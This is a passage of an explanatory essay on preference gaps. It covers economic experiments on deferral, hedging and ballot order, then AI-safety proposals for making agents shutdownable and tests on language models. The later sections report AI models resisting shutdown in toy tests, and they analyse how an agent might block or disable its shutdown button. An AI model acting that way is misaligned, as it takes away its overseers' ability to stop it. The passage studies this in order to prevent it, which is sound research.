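The agents in the arguments so far have gaps by stipulation. To find out whether real people have gaps, researchers can observe only their choices, and varied choices alone can't distinguish a gap from indifference. If people have to pick one option, as in most experiments, a gap can also look just like a preference.

Economists have therefore given subjects other ways to respond. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment in which Danan and Ziegelmeyer came close to running the dollar test. Subjects could commit to a lottery plus a small bonus, commit to cash plus the same bonus, or give up the bonus and choose a week later between the lottery and the cash. Danan and Ziegelmeyer counted subjects who turned down both bonuses as having a gap. An indifferent person would take either bonus,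 but someone with a gap might take one too, and a person who expects to know her preferences better in a week has a reason to wait.

### Paying to put off a choice

Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked whether people contradict themselves less when nobody forces them to choose. They ran two experiments at the University of St Andrews, one in 2013–14 and one in 2018. Subjects saw all 26 possible menus of two or more headsets from a set of five. The headsets had similar prices but were hard to compare; for example, the only wireless one came from a less familiar brand.

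One group had to pick a headset from every menu. The other group could also answer "I'm not choosing now". At the end, a computer drew one menu for each subject. Each subject then had to pick from that menu, and one in four won the headset they picked. Winners who had deferred at that menu lost £1 of their payment (50p in 2018), and winners who changed an earlier pick lost £4 (£6 in 2018).

| Both experiments together | Forced to choose | Free to defer |
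|---|---|---|
| Subjects | 128 | 154 |
| Subjects whose picks contained no reversal or cycle | 57% | 71% |
| Average number of picks to discard before the rest fit one ranking | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Share with no reversal or cycle, minus the share expected from random picking | 57% | 61% |

The 14-point difference in consistency is statistically significant when the experiments are pooled, but not in either one alone. People who defer make fewer picks, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Random picking at the same menus would have produced a consistent record about 10% of the time in the second group and almost never in the first. Subtracting these rates reduces the difference to about 4 points, so much of the original difference may come from answering fewer questions.

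The subjects' answers to a questionnaire about indecisiveness are better evidence that forcing a choice creates conflicts. In the forced group, 47% of the most indecisive third were consistent, compared with 70% of the most decisive third. In the group that could defer, the figures were 78% and 72%. Forcing seems to have made the people most likely to have gaps less consistent. But the subjects answered the questionnaire after making their choices, so a frustrating session may have affected their answers.

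Subjects who had to choose also became more consistent with practice. Their odds of an inconsistent pick fell by about 5% with each menu, while the other group showed no clear trend. If we ignore everyone's first five picks, the difference between the groups shrinks from 14 points to 8. We would expect this if people fill gaps hastily at first, creating cycles, and then settle on a ranking.

About a third of the subjects who could defer did so at least once. Costa-Gomes and colleagues compared two models of their behaviour. In one, a person has a complete ranking and always picks the best headset. In the other, she has a transitive ranking with gaps and defers unless she prefers one headset to all the others on the menu. The model with gaps fitted better for 81% of those who deferred, and fitted 30% of them perfectly. One subject, for instance, preferred each of two headsets to the same two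 others, but deferred whenever she had to choose between the first two. However, the comparison favours the model with gaps, because the complete-ranking model never allows deferral and so every deferral counts against it.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone doesn't show a preference gap. Subjects in the first experiment could try the headsets before their final pick, so they may have deferred to learn more. Subjects in the second could not, yet they deferred about as often, which makes this explanation less likely. A more serious problem is that 58 people in the first experiment paid to put off choosing from a menu with only one headset, which a gap between headsets can't explain. Costa-Gomes and colleagues left these people out, and report that including them makes the main results stronger. A third experiment, with lotteries instead of headsets, found no overall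 difference in consistency between the two groups.

### Separating a gap from a tie and from a hedge

Similarly, choosing to randomise does not show that a person has a preference gap. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), as summarised by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, let people choose between a bet with known odds and one with unknown odds, or leave the choice to a randomising device. Half of them used the device more than once. In a later experiment, about half of these repeat users never paid a small sum to use it, and about a third always did. Paying suggests that a person likes the mixture itself, as the cautious official liked tossing a coin between her two policies even though she had a complete ranking.

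Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, designed an experiment to tell these cases apart. They showed 218 students at the University of Toronto pairs of shapes and let them bet on which was larger, for a prize of 30 Canadian dollars. Everyone prefers the prize to nothing, so any gap must come from unsettled beliefs. In each of 12 rounds, a subject answered three questions:

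- How high a chance of winning would a lottery need before you preferred it to a bet on the left-hand shape? You may answer with a range.
- How high would it need to be for the right-hand shape?
- Which shape do you want to bet on, or in what proportions do you want to mix the bets?

The computer then drew a lottery at random. If the lottery's chance of winning was above the subject's range, she got the lottery, and if it was below, she got the bet. If it was inside the range, a coin toss decided which she got.

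A subject who maximises expected utility gives two single numbers that add up to 100%. If a subject instead gives the range 45–55% for each shape, a complete ranking can't explain her answers, even if she likes to hedge.

1. Suppose the lottery has a 54% chance of winning. She could have had it for certain but chose a coin toss between it and the left-hand bet. If her preferences are complete, she finds that toss at least as good as the lottery.
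2. The same holds for a toss between the lottery and the right-hand bet.
3. If she likes hedging, or at least doesn't mind it, an even mixture of the two tosses is also at least as good as the lottery.
4. Half the time this mixture gives her the lottery. The other half it gives her a bet on a shape picked by a fair coin, which wins half the time whichever shape is larger. Her overall chance of winning is therefore 52%.
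5. So she finds a 52% chance of the prize at least as good as a 54% chance, which nobody who wants the prize does.

If she has a preference gap, the argument fails at step 1, because her choice of the coin toss shows only that she does not prefer the lottery to it.

Subjects mixed their bets in 63% of rounds, and Halevy and colleagues sort these rounds by what could explain them.

| Possible explanation for mixing | Share of rounds with mixing |
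|---|---|
| A tie, with both bets valued at exactly 50% | 32% |
| A complete ranking that favours hedging | 38% |
| Neither | 30% |

They attribute the last group to gaps and regard it as a minimum, since people with gaps may also give answers that a complete ranking could explain. But a few of these rounds contain no ranges and may be slips. At least once, 73% of subjects gave answers that no complete ranking of this kind allows, as did 63% of those who did well on a quiz about the rules.

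Two of the pairs show the difference between a gap and a tie. One was a pair of squares and the other a pair of rectangles with almost the same areas. Subjects were about equally good at picking the larger shape, with 58% right for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at exactly 50% in half the rounds with squares and only 18% of those with rectangles. They gave at least one range in 32% of rounds with squares and 54% of those with rectangles. Comparing rectangles means weighing height against width, which seems to produce gaps where comparing squares produces ties.

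The results rule out the combination of completeness, a weak form of transitivity and a liking for hedging, so a person with complete preferences could also fail the test by sometimes disliking hedging. Halevy and colleagues report that confusion and ambiguity seeking do not explain their results. The test also relies on subjects treating each question separately. It covers only gaps in belief, so it can't show whether the choice between law and the clarinet involves a preference gap.

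Subjects who gave a range passed up a small gain. Suppose a subject answers 50% instead of 45–55%. When the draw falls between 45% and 55%, she still gets the bet half the time, but she gets the lottery only when it is one of the better ones. This raises her chance of winning in those cases by about 1.25 percentage points, whatever she thinks about the shapes. As with John and David's pizza, she could get this gain by following a plan, without filling the gap, so passing it up is not evidence that having a gap is irrational.

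### Ballot order in Ohio

Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, look for preference gaps using data that record only how many people chose each option. They use Lorain County's votes in two 2018 races for the Ohio Supreme Court. The ballot did not show the candidates' parties, and the order of the names varied by precinct.

Everyone who prefers a candidate votes for that candidate, so the share of voters who prefer a candidate can't exceed that candidate's vote share. If the order of names doesn't affect preferences, this must hold for both orders. Beresteanu and Rigotti estimate that Donnelly got 67.5% of the vote against Baldwin when his name came first and 64.9% when it came second. So at most 64.9% preferred Donnelly and at most 32.5% preferred Baldwin, which leaves at least 2.6% of those who voted in the race with no preference. The same calculation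 gives 3.3% for the other race, between Stewart and DeGenaro.

These figures can't distinguish a gap from a tie, because a voter who is indifferent between two unfamiliar names may also pick the first one. Beresteanu and Rigotti assume that exact ties never occur. That assumption is standard in this kind of work but matters a great deal here, and it can't be tested by making one candidate slightly better. They also treat their estimates as exact, and they note that the effect of ballot order varies between counties and is negative in some.

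About a quarter of the people who turned out left these two races blank. In each of the six statewide races with party labels, at most about 5% did. If everyone who left a race blank had a gap, more than a quarter of voters had one in each race. But some may have had a mild preference and doubted that they knew enough to vote. The vote shares alone are also consistent with nobody being able to rank the candidates. Beresteanu and Rigotti rule this out by assuming that registered Democrats and Republicans consider only their own party's candidate.

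### Giving an AI system a gap about shutdown

Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately creating preference gaps in AI agents. An agent with almost any goal can achieve more of it by running for longer, so it has a reason to resist being shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* cites tests in toy settings in which leading AI models did resist. *The Shutdown Problem* proposes training agents to have no preference between outcomes in which they are shut down after different lengths of time. They would keep their preferences between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time, so they would still have goals to pursue.

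Suppose an agent collects coins until someone shuts it down. It prefers an early shutdown with four coins to an early shutdown with three, but has a preference gap between either of these and a late shutdown with five. The two careers example has the same structure, with a dollar in place of the coin. Indifference could not replace the gap, because an indifferent agent would prefer the late shutdown if it came with one more coin.

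The preference gap alone doesn't stop the agent from interfering with its shutdown button. For example, it might still spend a coin to make an early shutdown less likely.

| Plan | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Average coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 80% chance, with 3 coins | 20% chance, with 6 coins | 3.6 |
| Block the button | 20% chance, with 2 coins | 80% chance, with 5 coins | 4.4 |

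An agent that maximises its average number of coins blocks the button. So does an agent that follows a completion on which every late shutdown is better than every early one. On the opposite completion, leaving the button alone is better. Because the agent's completions rank the two plans differently, coherence permits either. Thornley therefore adds a principle called Timestep Dominance, which requires the agent to prefer one gamble to another if the first is at least as good given each possible shutdown time and better given at least one. Leaving the button alone gives the agent one more coin whatever the shutdown time, so the agent must do that.

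An agent that always follows this principle can't have a completion that ranks gambles by expected utility.

1. Compare a nearly certain early shutdown with 1 coin, and otherwise a late one with 100, with a nearly certain late shutdown with 99 coins, and otherwise an early one with none. The agent must prefer the first, which gives it one more coin at either time.
2. By the same reasoning with the times swapped, it must prefer a nearly certain late shutdown with 1 coin to a nearly certain early one with 99.
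3. Let "nearly certain" approach certainty. The completion must rank an early shutdown with 1 coin at least as high as a late one with 99, and a late shutdown with 1 coin at least as high as an early one with 99.
4. At any given time, 99 coins are better than 1. The completion would therefore contain a strict cycle.

An agent with this preference gap can still satisfy coherent extendability if transitivity is the only rule, but not if independence and continuity are rules too. This doesn't count against Thornley's design, since he wants an agent that is useful and doesn't resist shutdown, whether or not it is ideally rational. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proves that the gap, together with other conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely shutdown is at each time.

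A more practical objection is that Timestep Dominance rules out resistance only if the agent must give up something it values to resist. An agent with idle capacity might be able to disable the button without giving up anything. Thornley responds to the trammelling objection that the agent already strictly prefers not to resist, and filling gaps doesn't reverse a strict preference.

### Training agents to choose at random

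In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues tried to train this behaviour into simple agents that collect coins in gridworlds, small worlds made of squares. In some gridworlds, an agent can press a button to delay its shutdown. The training reward is lower when the agent keeps choosing the same length of run.

A simplified version shows why this leads to random choice. Suppose an agent does two runs and gets a reward of 1 for each run in which it collects as many coins as that length allows, except that the second reward drops to 0.9 if both runs have the same length. If it always picks the long run, it gets 1.9 in total. If it can't remember the first run, it does best by picking each length with equal probability, which gives 1.95 on average. The agent still has a reason to collect every coin it can, whichever length it picks. Thornley and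 colleagues report that their agents learned both to collect coins effectively and to vary the length of their runs.

Cullen and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that their agents came close to the best possible scores for usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the number of coins an agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available run length. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the same kind of training to language models.

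These results show that the training method works in small worlds. They are weaker evidence that the agents have preference gaps, because the training directly rewards random choice and an indifferent agent might also choose at random. A more informative test would improve one length of run and check whether the agent still chose evenly, as in the dollar test. The proposal also depends on an agent without a preference between lengths not spending resources to change its chances of each, which *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* calls plausible. But about a third of Cettolin and Riedl's repeat randomisers always paid to randomise. An agent that chooses evenly when the choice uses no resources might still spend resources to change the odds, and only a test where changing them uses resources would show whether it does.

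### Asking language models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of described outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". Larger models chose more decisively and with fewer cycles, and the researchers took the decisiveness as a sign of growing completeness.

A model that may answer only "A" or "B" can't report a preference gap, so decisive answers are weak evidence that it has none. The model may be filling the gap in a way its other preferences don't determine, just as someone who can't compare two careers might always say law when forced to choose. Split answers could come from a tie, a gap or a habit of favouring whichever option comes first. Costa-Gomes and colleagues quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that intransitive choices often appear when people have to choose between options they can't compare, so a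 cycle in forced answers might disappear if the model could decline to answer.

The experiments on people suggest better questions to ask a model. A researcher could let the model decline to choose for a small penalty, or run the dollar test on a pair of options between which its answers are split. The dollar test works only if the model reliably notices the improvement when it compares the two versions of the option directly.
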